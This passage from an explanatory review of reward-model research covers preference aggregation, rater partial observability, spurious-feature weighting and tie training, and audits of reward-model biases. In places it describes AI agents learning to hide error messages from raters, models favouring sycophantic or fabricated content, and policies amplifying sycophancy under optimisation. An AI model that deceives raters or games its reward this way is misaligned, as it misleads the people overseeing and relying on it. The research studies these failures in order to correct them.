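Suppose each rater always picks the response they value more, and A beats both B and C 60% of the time, for an average win rate of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C 90% of the time, so it averages 65%. C averages 25%. The fitted scores put B about 0.15 points ahead of A, even though most raters prefer A to B and A's average value is more than twice B's. Without C in the dataset, A would score higher than B. Xing finds the same kind of reversal when raters agree about values but pay more attention to some comparisons than to others.

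No fitting method can always recover the raters' average values from comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest. B is then better by one point on average. If B is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, it is worse by one point. The vote is 50–50 in both cases, so it can't show which option has the higher average. It is debatable whether the average is the right target, since it requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

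Pooling comparisons preserves the order of the average scores if the hidden context adds random variation to each response independently, with the same distribution for every response and an average of zero. This condition reasonably describes inattentive clicking, but not a habit of favouring long answers, which raises the average scores of long answers without changing those of short ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data so that a reward model could not guess from the prompt whether helpfulness or harmlessness was being judged. They gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52% of pairs, compared with 4%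 for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

One remedy is to train reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response, which widens where the data conflict. In one version, judging responses by the low end of the range cut the preference for harmful responses from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This works because helpfulness and harmlessness favor different responses, so the data conflict. But if nearly all raters overrate a confident answer, their choices don't conflict, and the range doesn't widen to reveal the error.

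### Modelling what the rater can see

Some errors arise because raters see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can hide error messages. If the reader takes a log without errors as a good sign, ordinary training rewards the agent for hiding them, because the reward model learns how good the agent's work looks to the reader.

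Lang and colleagues then ask how much better developers could do if they knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log. In their model, the rater scores a log by averaging the value of everything that might have produced it, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is. With unlimited comparisons, developers can determine these averages up to a constant, but they still can't distinguish between sets of underlying values that give the same averages.

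This ambiguity is sometimes serious. In one published example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases equally likely and scores the log at 8. Both installations could be worth 8 to the rater, or the one without hidden errors could be worth 6 and the one with them 10, since both pairs average 8. An agent trained on the second pair of values would learn to hide errors, even though the developers had modeled the rater's beliefs exactly right.

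In another example the ambiguity disappears. Lang and colleagues assume that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its states, and here any change to the values that follows this rule would alter at least one of the rater's averages. They also simulated four cases, in which ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

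Inferring values from comparisons depends most on the assumption that developers know the rater's beliefs. Preference data can't support this assumption, because beliefs and values affect choices only in combination. Suppose two raters both value a clean installation at 10. One thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, and values a concealed failure at −10. The other thinks the chance is 50% but hardly minds concealed failures, valuing them at 6. Both give the silent log an expected value of 8, so they make the same choices despite their different beliefs and values.

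Developers could collect a new kind of data by asking raters what they think happened. The answers need not be perfect, since Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about beliefs cause only small mistakes about values when there is no ambiguity. However, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives an error bound in which extra comparisons reduce the statistical error but not the error due to wrong beliefs. Neither kind of data helps when a rater saw everything and preferred a response because they enjoyed its flattery.

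### Using differences between raters

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, take a more optimistic view. They assume that a small number of underlying factors generate each response, and that some of these are spurious. They prove that one can recover the remaining factors in two situations. ("Recover" here means finding a representation that contains the same information, not a labelled list of what people value.)

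In one situation, developers can measure a proxy, such as length, for the spurious factors. The method keeps the factors that are statistically independent of this proxy, provided that changes in the proxy noticeably affect all the other factors. The key assumption is that independence from length separates what people value from what they do not. Preference data could show that thoroughness correlates with length, but not whether that makes thoroughness spurious. If thoroughness isn't spurious, the method discards something people want.

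In the other situation nobody has named the spurious factor, but each judgment is labeled with the rater who made it. Each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the factors, and if the raters vary enough, one can recover the factors they all use. These shared factors are the genuine ones if every rater uses every genuine factor and no spurious factor is used by all of them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone used would be indistinguishable from a genuine one.

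As the rater pool grows, one of these conditions becomes easier to meet and the other harder. With thousands of raters, at least one probably ignores length, which is enough in theory to show that length is spurious. But at least one probably ignores accuracy too, so accuracy would also count as spurious. So would a value that matters to a minority, such as the grants for poorer students. Preference data with rater identities could support a claim about which factors all raters use, but not the further claim that those factors are the ones people value.

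Ng and colleagues tested only the case where developers can measure a stand-in for the bias. In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that it usually appeared in the preferred answer, and varied how often it did so in the test data. Because they had added the bias themselves, they knew what to remove. Their reward model's accuracy never fell below 63%, while an ordinary one fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

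### Response times and interventions

Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from inconsistent choices. *Time Will Tell* (2018) shows that response times can replace assumptions about the noise in those choices, provided the times follow a certain pattern. Response times could therefore help distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. But a rater misled by a confident answer may choose it quickly, so a fast choice is not evidence that the preference is free of error.

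Another option is to intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time, but the user overlooks a quarter of the successes. The user will then choose with exactly the same probabilities as an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60% of the time, so an observer who only watches their choices can never tell the two apart.

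An observer who can force an option to fail many times in a row can detect some biases. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. But the observer can't detect a tendency to overlook some successes this way, because a user with only that bias reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

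This model describes repeated choices with feedback, not preference comparisons, but researchers can test raters in a similar way by planting errors in responses, as Wu and Aji did, and checking whether raters mark those responses down. Like the forced failures, planted errors are informative because the researchers know the truth independently of the choices. Researchers can plant an error about a drug interaction, but they have no independently known correct answer for how much comfort to offer someone who has quarrelled with a friend.

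## How fitting to preferences gives weight to surface features

A reward model can learn to favour long answers even from raters who don't care about length. If better answers tend to be longer, length helps to predict which answer raters prefer, and fitting the model to their choices may give length *spurious weight*, meaning influence on the score that it should not have. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) explains when this happens, why larger datasets do not prevent it, and how adding pairs of equally good answers can reduce it.

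Their theory covers surface features that predict choices because of which responses happen to be in the dataset, and it assumes that these features do not sway raters. The studies of tone and flattery described earlier suggest that surface features often do sway raters, and the remedy works less well when they do.

### From average differences to weights

Moya and colleagues describe each response with a list of numbers called features. *Causal* features determine what the response is worth, and *spurious* features do not. In the example below, accuracy is the only causal feature and length the only spurious one. (The example assumes that people don't want longer answers, though Bu and colleagues argued that they sometimes do.) For each comparison, we subtract the rejected response's features from those of the chosen response, which gives a difference in accuracy, Δ_c, and a difference in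 length, Δ_s.

The analysis uses DPO, which fits the policy directly to comparisons, and assumes that a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. Training changes the weights on accuracy and length by θ_c and θ_s, and the loss on one comparison is

−log σ(z), where z = β(θ_c Δ_c + θ_s Δ_s)

Fitting a separate reward model is the same problem with β = 1 and starting weights of zero, so the results apply to both methods.

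Each comparison pulls the weights toward the features of the chosen response. The pull is proportional to 1 − σ(z), so it weakens as the model becomes more confident that this response wins. For small z, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4. (The error is below 0.02 as long as z lies between −1 and 1.) Training settles where the pulls from all the comparisons cancel out, and with this approximation that happens when

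Σθ = (2/β)μ

Here μ contains the average differences between chosen and rejected responses, and Σ contains the averages of their squares and products. With one feature of each kind, this is a pair of equations:

Σ_cc θ_c + Σ_cs θ_s = (2/β) μ_c

Σ_cs θ_c + Σ_ss θ_s = (2/β) μ_s

Σ_cc and Σ_ss are the average squared differences in accuracy and in length. Σ_cs is the average of Δ_c times Δ_s, and it is positive when the more accurate response in a pair also tends to be the longer one.

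### Mean differences and correlations

Solving the two equations for the weight on length gives

θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − μ_c Σ_cs/Σ_cc) / (Σ_ss − Σ_cs²/Σ_cc)

Length can therefore gain weight in two ways. If chosen responses are longer on average (a mean difference, μ_s), the weight on length goes up. Length's correlation with accuracy, Σ_cs, can also produce a weight on length, even if chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average.

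Suppose β is 2, both average squared differences are 1, the correlation term Σ_cs is 0.6, and chosen responses are more accurate by 0.05 units on average. The formula then becomes θ_s = (μ_s − 0.03)/0.64. The table shows the weights for three values of the average difference in length.

| Average difference in length | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
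| 0.03 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.078 | −0.047 |

Since accurate responses tend to be longer, an accuracy lead of 0.05 should come with a length lead of about 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If chosen responses are longer by 0.04, accuracy doesn't account for the extra 0.01, so the model gives length a positive weight. If chosen responses are more accurate but no longer than rejected ones, the best explanation is that shorter responses win at equal accuracy, so the model penalises length. A developer who balanced a dataset so that chosen responses were no longer than rejected ones, but left the correlation between accuracy and length in place, would introduce this penalty.

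Moya and colleagues prove that if either the mean difference or the correlation is present, the spurious weight is almost never exactly zero. The exceptions are cases like the middle row, where the two effects cancel. If the averages could take any values, this cancellation would have probability zero.

But the averages come from raters' choices, which can make them cancel. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and score responses on accuracy alone, at 0.1 points per unit. In this case, shown in the middle row, their choices produce an average accuracy difference of about 0.05 and, because accurate responses tend to be longer, an average length difference of about 0.03. More generally, if raters' choices are a logistic function of causal features that the model can represent, a fit to unlimited data recovers their rule and gives spurious features no weight. Correlation in the dataset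 therefore produces a lasting spurious weight only if something else also goes wrong.

The model's features may leave out part of what raters value. For example, if raters reward clear explanations and longer answers tend to be clearer, a model that represents clarity poorly will use length as a proxy for it.

Another is that training stops early. At the first step, the weights move in proportion to the average differences, so length gains weight alongside accuracy even in the middle row. With very small training steps, the weight on length rises to about 0.012, when the weight on accuracy is about 0.030. It then falls back toward zero. If training stopped at the peak, the model would keep the weight on length.

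Moya and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in simulations with five causal and five spurious features. When they set the averages and correlations without simulating raters, the spurious weights approached the values the formula predicts. When they simulated raters who judged only the causal features, the spurious weights first overshot the prediction, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to values of z too large for the approximation. Incomplete training may also explain part of it.

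### Why more data does not help

The formula for the weights does not depend on the number of comparisons. With a thousand comparisons, a developer gets a rough estimate of μ and Σ, so the fitted weight on length may differ noticeably from 0.016. With a million from the same source, the weight will be very close to 0.016, so collecting more of the same data does not bring it to zero.

Moya and colleagues divide a model's shortfall in a new setting into two parts. The first comes from estimating the weights on limited data and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second comes from differences between the training data and the new setting, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. Comparisons collected in the new setting could reduce it, because they would have different averages and correlations.

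The spurious weight does little harm as long as length still predicts quality as it did in training. If the relation reverses, so that the better response is 0.04 units shorter on average, the model favors the better response less strongly. With the weights from the top row of the table, the model's average lead for the better response, measured by z, falls by almost half, from about 0.0053 to 0.0028.

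Optimising a policy against a reward model may itself cause such a change. The policy can make its answers longer without making them more accurate, and length then stops being a good sign of accuracy.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called *tie training*. A tie is a pair of responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in their spurious features, for example two equally accurate answers of different lengths. Developers pick the "chosen" response of each tie at random, add these pairs to the ordinary comparisons, and train as before.

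Random labels on two equally accurate responses push the model toward giving both the same score. If the model scores the longer response higher, a label for the shorter one changes the model more than a label for the longer one, so on average the gap shrinks toward zero. Because the responses are equally accurate, the model can reduce the gap only by giving less weight to length.

In the example, suppose that ties make up half of the dataset and that their average squared difference in length is 1. Ties do not differ in accuracy, and their random labels make the average difference in length zero. They therefore halve every average in μ and Σ except Σ_ss, which stays at 1. For the top row of the table, the equations become

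0.5 θ_c + 0.3 θ_s = 0.025

0.3 θ_c + θ_s = 0.02

The weight on length falls from 0.016 to about 0.006. The weight on accuracy rises from 0.041 to 0.046, because the fit now attributes less of the preference for accurate responses to their length. In the bottom row, the penalty on length shrinks from −0.047 to −0.018. In the middle row, the ties change nothing.

More ties, or ties with larger differences in length, reduce the weight further. With several spurious features, the proof requires an extra condition to rule out sets of ties that would increase the model's reliance on some of them. A dataset containing only ties would bring the spurious weights to zero, but the model would learn nothing about accuracy from it.

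When two responses are nearly equal, surface features are most likely to decide a rater's choice because there is little else to go on. Having raters look harder at these pairs and label the slightly better response, instead of labeling at random, could therefore add to the spurious weight. Random labels ignore the rater's guess. Moya and colleagues also argue that the two responses need only be nearly equal in value.

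Developers could instead collect pairs in which the shorter response is better. These pairs correct the weight on length faster, but someone must first suspect length and measure it, and too many such pairs will teach the model to penalize long answers. Ties stop having an effect once the weight reaches zero. They also work on features that nobody has thought of, as long as some of the tied responses differ in them.

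To find the ties, Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting responses to change their length, style or formatting without changing their content. When nobody knows which features to suspect, they suggest constructing pairs from different prompts. They leave open how to find ties automatically on a large scale.

### Tests on a network and on hotel recommendations

The formula assumes that a model reweights a fixed list of features, but real networks may not do this. Moya and colleagues therefore used a random nonlinear function to mix causal and spurious features, and trained a small neural network on the result. They then tested it on pairs in which the spurious features pointed to the worse response. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the network must have relied heavily on the spurious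 features.

When ties made up a quarter of about 32,000 training pairs, accuracy on the same test rose to about 70%. With fewer pairs, ties made little visible difference. This fits the theory that ties reduce the part of the error that remains when data are plentiful.

In another experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned to recommend one of two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other, spurious attributes, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality but were almost perfectly correlated with it in training. The table gives the model's accuracy when this correlation was the same as in training, absent or reversed. *Informative* ties are pairs of equally good hotels that differ strongly in the spurious attributes.

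| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Adding informative ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87%, without lowering it under the original correlation. The ties also gave the models more training data, but this does not explain why informative ties did better than the same number of less informative ones.

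The gain of 23 percentage points under reversal may overstate the improvement, because a model that had learned to dislike new buildings and large lobbies would also do well on that test. When the spurious attributes carried no information, a preference in either direction could only lower accuracy. In that test, informative ties raised accuracy by nine points, and less informative ties did almost as well. A model that ignored the spurious attributes should have scored about the same on all three tests, but neither model trained with ties did.

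The hotel attributes were also much more strongly correlated than, say, length and quality are likely to be in real answers. When every good hotel is also new and large, the comparisons contain almost no evidence about which of these attributes matters. Ties supply that evidence, so this is a favourable test of their usefulness. Moya and colleagues have not yet tested the method on natural preference data.

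### Choosing which ties to use

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties are worth training on. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. In the less demanding of their two methods, developers first train a model on ordinary comparisons, then measure how far apart it scores the responses in each tie. They keep the ties with the largest gaps and train a new model on these and the original comparisons.

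Training on a tie with a large gap pushes the weights harder. When there are several spurious features, that push may not help, because the model also readjusts its other weights. The more compute-intensive method estimates how each tie affects the model's overall reliance on spurious features. Under simplifying assumptions about how the ties vary, choosing ties by the gap is the best method that uses only the model's scores.

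The researchers tested selection on a new version of the hotel task, again with the correlation reversed. With 500 ties, choosing them by the gap gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for choosing them at random. They also tested selection on pairs of safe and unsafe responses from an existing dataset, in which the safe response was always the preferred one. They inserted blue diamond emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test. They then made ties by deleting every diamond from a safe response. With 500 of these ties, accuracy was 68.4% when they chose the ties with the largest gaps and 59.3% when they chose ties at random.

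Their simulations also show how a model can give weight to spurious features even when raters ignore them. The simulated raters judged a quality that the model could not observe, and the causal and spurious features were both imperfect signs of it. The spurious features therefore contained information about quality that the causal ones lacked, just as length stood in for clarity in the earlier example.

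Giving up this information by training a linear model on all the available ties lowered the model's accuracy under the original correlation from 86.0% to 84.2%. When the spurious features became uninformative, accuracy rose from 71.0% without ties to 81.1% with all of them. Whether training on ties is worthwhile depends on how likely the correlation is to stop holding once people use the system.

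### When raters respond to the surface feature

Moya and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay the same when a response's spurious features change but its causal features don't. This is doubtful for real raters. The results of Hosking and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer gets more votes when it sounds more confident, and if so, the assumption fails for confident tone.

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model but give about 0.081 points for each unit of accuracy and 0.031 for each unit of length. Their choices then produce average differences of 0.05 in accuracy and 0.04 in length, as in the top row of the earlier table. With β = 2, the fitted weights are half the raters' own, or 0.041 and 0.016. The fit describes these raters exactly, and its weight on length is spurious only as a measure of what people value.

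The comparisons cannot show whether length gained its weight this way or by standing in for an unmeasured quality such as clarity. (Some of the simulated raters that Moya and colleagues used in their linear tests also responded to spurious features, so part of the weight in those tests was an accurate account of the raters.)

This kind of bias also affects which responses raters call equal. The raters in the example will consider two responses equally good if one is a unit longer and about 0.38 units less accurate than the other, although the shorter one is better.

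If developers fill half of the dataset with such pairs and label them at random, the weights remain at 0.041 and 0.016. The model has learned to trade length against accuracy at the same rate as the raters, so it already scores the two responses in each pair equally and the random labels have no effect.

This matters because asking raters is the easiest way to collect ties. Elliott Thornley, who worked on both papers, has the impression that some companies already let raters mark two responses as about equally good but leave these pairs out of training. Training on these pairs could reduce the weight given to features that do not influence the raters, while leaving the raters' own biases in place.

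Choosing ties by the gap in the model's scores could do harm. A large gap may mean one response really is better and the raters missed the difference. Random labels would then train the model to ignore it too. The published tests avoid this problem because the researchers constructed the ties themselves and knew the responses were at least roughly equal in quality.

Developers can do the same when they know how to change a surface feature without changing the value of a response. If they pad an answer with words that add nothing, the original and the padded version form a real tie. The reduction from 0.016 to 0.006 then holds even if the weight came from biased raters, because the calculation depends only on the averages. But the developers must judge that the extra words are worthless, and other repairs for known biases also require this kind of judgment. It is easy to defend for padding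 but harder for a comforting tone.

Thornley accepted this limit in an online discussion of the method. A commenter asked whether ties could help when a response looks good to a fallible judge but isn't good. Thornley replied that the method is meant for models that learn the wrong rule from correct labels, and doesn't solve incorrect labels.

The commenter then described a case in which raters choose by a quick impression that correlates at about 0.8 with real quality. A more careful judgment correlates at 0.95 but shares many of the quick impression's errors. Developers could use the careful judgment to find ties, even if they can't use it for the whole dataset. Thornley agreed that this would reduce the weight the model gives to features that affect only the quick impression, but said it could not make the model more accurate than the careful judgment.

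How much this helps depends on the bias. Ties chosen by a careful judge could reduce the weight on confident tone, because the judge can find confident errors by checking the facts. But if the judge still rates a flattering response as highly as a franker, more useful one, and developers accept that pair as a tie, training on it won't correct the mistake.

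## What reward models and the systems trained on them come to favour

Researchers can test a reward model for surface preferences directly by having it score pairs of responses and comparing its preferences with people's choices on the same pairs. The results show that reward models' preferences about surface features sometimes differ from people's, and that a policy trained on their scores can come to produce a feature regularly even when the reward model favours it only slightly.

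### Rewriting a response twice

Counterfactual pairs can show whether a reward model responds to length itself or to something that often accompanies it, such as thoroughness. Researchers usually make these pairs by asking a language model to rewrite a response, but the rewriter may also fix a typo or smooth an awkward phrase. The difference in reward between the original and the rewrite would then include the effect of those changes.

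A method called RATE deals with this by having a language model rewrite the response twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again. Researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. The model's habits affect both rewrites, so their effects should largely cancel out.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied this method to four open reward models and five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority as the human verdict. Paid online participants judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those were about research on language processing.

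The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at more than 50%. People preferred the version with more jargon in about 21% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 47.5%. Picking the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would produce about 49% disagreement, so the models did no better than chance at predicting people's preferences on these pairs. The models favoured the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people favoured it in 34%. The models and people largely agreed on structure, both favouring the list in about nine out of ten pairs.

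Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often their raters agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure. The raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, though they could also vote for a tie, which probably lowers these figures a little. No reward model could reliably match verdicts this noisy, so the 40.6% disagreement with the majority on sycophancy means little. The evidence on length is better, because the gap between 60% and 34% is a difference in overall rates and doesn't depend on the verdict for any one pair. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those raters knew what the study was about.

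The length pairs also differ in content. In a published example about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. The models may prefer longer versions partly because of such details, though people still tended to choose the shorter ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices, and found an average correlation of +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but this ignores the signs. The signs matter more, because they show that on average the model tended to prefer responses with more of a feature, while people slightly tended to prefer responses with less.

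Developers increasingly use general-purpose language models as judges, and these models are also biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic version of a response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

### Who labelled the training data

All four reward models learned from the Skywork collection, a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these comparisons. When only one of the two responses was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The researchers call these human choices and suggest that the reward models magnified a mild human preference.

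But people made few of these choices. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward* how they assembled the collection and where the labels came from.

| What decided which response was "chosen" | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from another reward model, ArmoRM | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| A rule about refusing or complying | 6,709 | 8% |
| People's helpfulness scores | 7,221 | 9% |

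Liu and colleagues list the annotators of the last two groups as human. In the third group, however, a rule ordered the responses: a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful, and compliance wins if it is benign. In the fourth, people scored the responses for helpfulness, and the higher score won. Fewer than one pair in ten therefore records people's view of which response was better. (Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2 of the collection, whose counts may differ slightly.)

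So the 65.5% mostly reflects what other models favoured, and it may not show that they favoured lists themselves. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ArmoRM pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting. It scored the version with bold text higher in 98% of pairs, but the version with a list higher in only 50.5%. Answers with lists may have won in the Skywork data because of other features they shared, such as bold text.

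So the reward models behind the 39.4% figure may have disagreed with people because they learned from other models, not because training distorted human choices. Either way, developers who use these models can't assume the scores reflect the judgments of ordinary raters, let alone what people value. The participants who rejected the jargon worked under much the same conditions as typical crowdworkers, spending a few minutes on a task for a dollar.

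A reward model can also fail to match its raters' judgments when the labels come from people. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained one on WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of these choices, and the reward model matched 61.5%. Yet among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. In the training comparisons where it confidently contradicted the rater, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

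Singhal and colleagues also used a dataset based on upvotes and one with machine-made preferences. The longer answer won more often in both (59.6% and 63.1%) than in the WebGPT data, but the reward models' correlations with length were lower, at 0.55 and 0.67. A model's reliance on length therefore depends on more than how often longer answers win in its data. It probably also depends on how much else the model learns, and the WebGPT model, which had the lowest accuracy of the three, had learned the least.

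Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair their reward models with extra training data. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, so that the model would train on examples where the response with the feature was rejected. With 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

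Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 23 and 17 percentage points. It fell by three points for length, and rose by about four for sycophancy and five for structure. These last three changes are within the margin of error, but a rise for structure would make sense, because the models already favoured lists about as much as people did and the new examples trained them to favour lists less.

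### Audits of newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. One of the recent models, a second-generation Skywork model, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so a preference for the wrong answer is clearly an error rather than a matter of taste.

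In a test for length bias, the models compared a wrong answer to a school maths problem with a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). The older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer models picked it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

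One of these newer models, which topped the leaderboard, still tended to score longer responses higher across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. The model may nonetheless penalise padding if longer responses there tend to be better, so a plain correlation can be misleading about the effect of length itself.

All five models were biased against uncertainty. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also rated assertive text too favourably, though the tests by Fein and colleagues do not show whether the models learned their bias from raters.

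To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so that ignorance of the answer could not explain agreement with a wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
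| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and their agreement with wrong suggestions ranges from 24% to 43%, so the starting model seems to matter as well as the preference comparisons. DeBERTa's result is harder to attribute to sycophancy, because it chose the correct answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, although it had picked that answer every time without the suggestion. Perhaps any addition to the prompt lowers its accuracy.

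These tests check for biases that researchers already suspected. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated the search for others in the same Skywork model. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. Other language models then make counterfactual pairs for each feature. The search keeps features that the reward model favours and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours, then proposes variations on them and repeats the process. Across 20 topics it produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts.

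Oddly, the reward model often gave higher scores to replies with three spaces between words. This emerged from a search that began with a sampled response containing a typo, but typos and doubled words lowered the score. The higher scores for extra spaces are unlikely to be a rater artifact, because raters would rarely have seen such text. More probably, the comparisons barely constrained the score for triple-spaced text, and training happened to settle on a positive value. Errors of this kind would remain even if every rater were careful and every dataset balanced.

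When users asked about events that never happened, adding subtle invented details raised a response's reward score by about 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size implies that raters would choose the version with invented details about 93% of the time, but the AI judge preferred it in only 16% of cases.

Wang and colleagues used the AI judge in place of people, which is probably safe for triple spaces but matters more for fabricated details. A judge that recognises the event as invented will mark the details down, but a human rater who has never heard of it and has two minutes to decide might favour them, as the reward model does.

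The model also favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not in general. People may well want the same, so a preference that varies with the prompt isn't necessarily an error.

Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of these biases. For example, if a policy almost never writes triple-spaced text, the reward model rarely has any to reward. It is also unclear how far either audit applies to the largest developers' products, since those developers generally keep their reward models private.

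### Implanting a format bias

Zhang and colleagues measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer a format. They removed every response with lists or bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. This model preferred lists in 51% of test pairs that differed only in formatting. They then added pairs of otherwise identical responses in which the preferred one had a list.

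When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, or a few hundred pairs, it reached 77.5%, and doubling that share raised it only to 79.5%. For bold text, a 0.7% share raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

The formula for spurious weights in the previous section helps to explain why so few pairs are enough. Suppose a share *f* of the comparisons differ by one unit in list formatting and in nothing else, that the list always wins, and that no other comparisons differ in it. The average difference μ_s and the average squared difference Σ_ss then both equal *f*. The weight depends on their ratio, so *f* cancels, and the weight is 2/β whether *f* is 1% or 50%. What counts is how consistently the format wins when it appears, not how often it appears. (Real training stops before it reaches this limit, so additional pairs still have some effect.)

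Real preference data seldom favours a format this consistently. In a set of about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. The gap was wider when GPT-4 judged responses for AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models: 43% of the preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 17% of the others. Developers who use a model like GPT-4 to filter or generate preference data could therefore unintentionally introduce a fairly consistent format preference.

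### Why optimisation enlarges a small bias

Because the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), one can work out how any property of the responses changes as developers lower β and let the policy move further. Let *f* be the property, such as length. At the start, when the policy has barely moved,

rate of change of average f, as 1/β increases = Cov(f, r)

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own responses to the prompt. If longer responses tend to score higher, responses get longer.

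In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse sycophancy by letting *f* be 1 if a response endorses the belief in the user's prompt and 0 if it doesn't. If *p* is the share of endorsing responses at the start, the covariance between *f* and reward is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average reward of endorsing responses and that of the others. So at first, endorsement becomes more common exactly when endorsing responses score higher on average. They also work out when biased raters produce such a gap, and derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing.

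Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses endorse a user's mistaken belief, and the reward model adds 0.2 points to the score of each one. Raters who chose the endorsing response 55% of the time would produce a gap of that size. With β at 1, the optimal policy endorses the belief in 34% of its responses. With β at 0.1, which means stronger optimisation against the same reward model, it does so in 76%.

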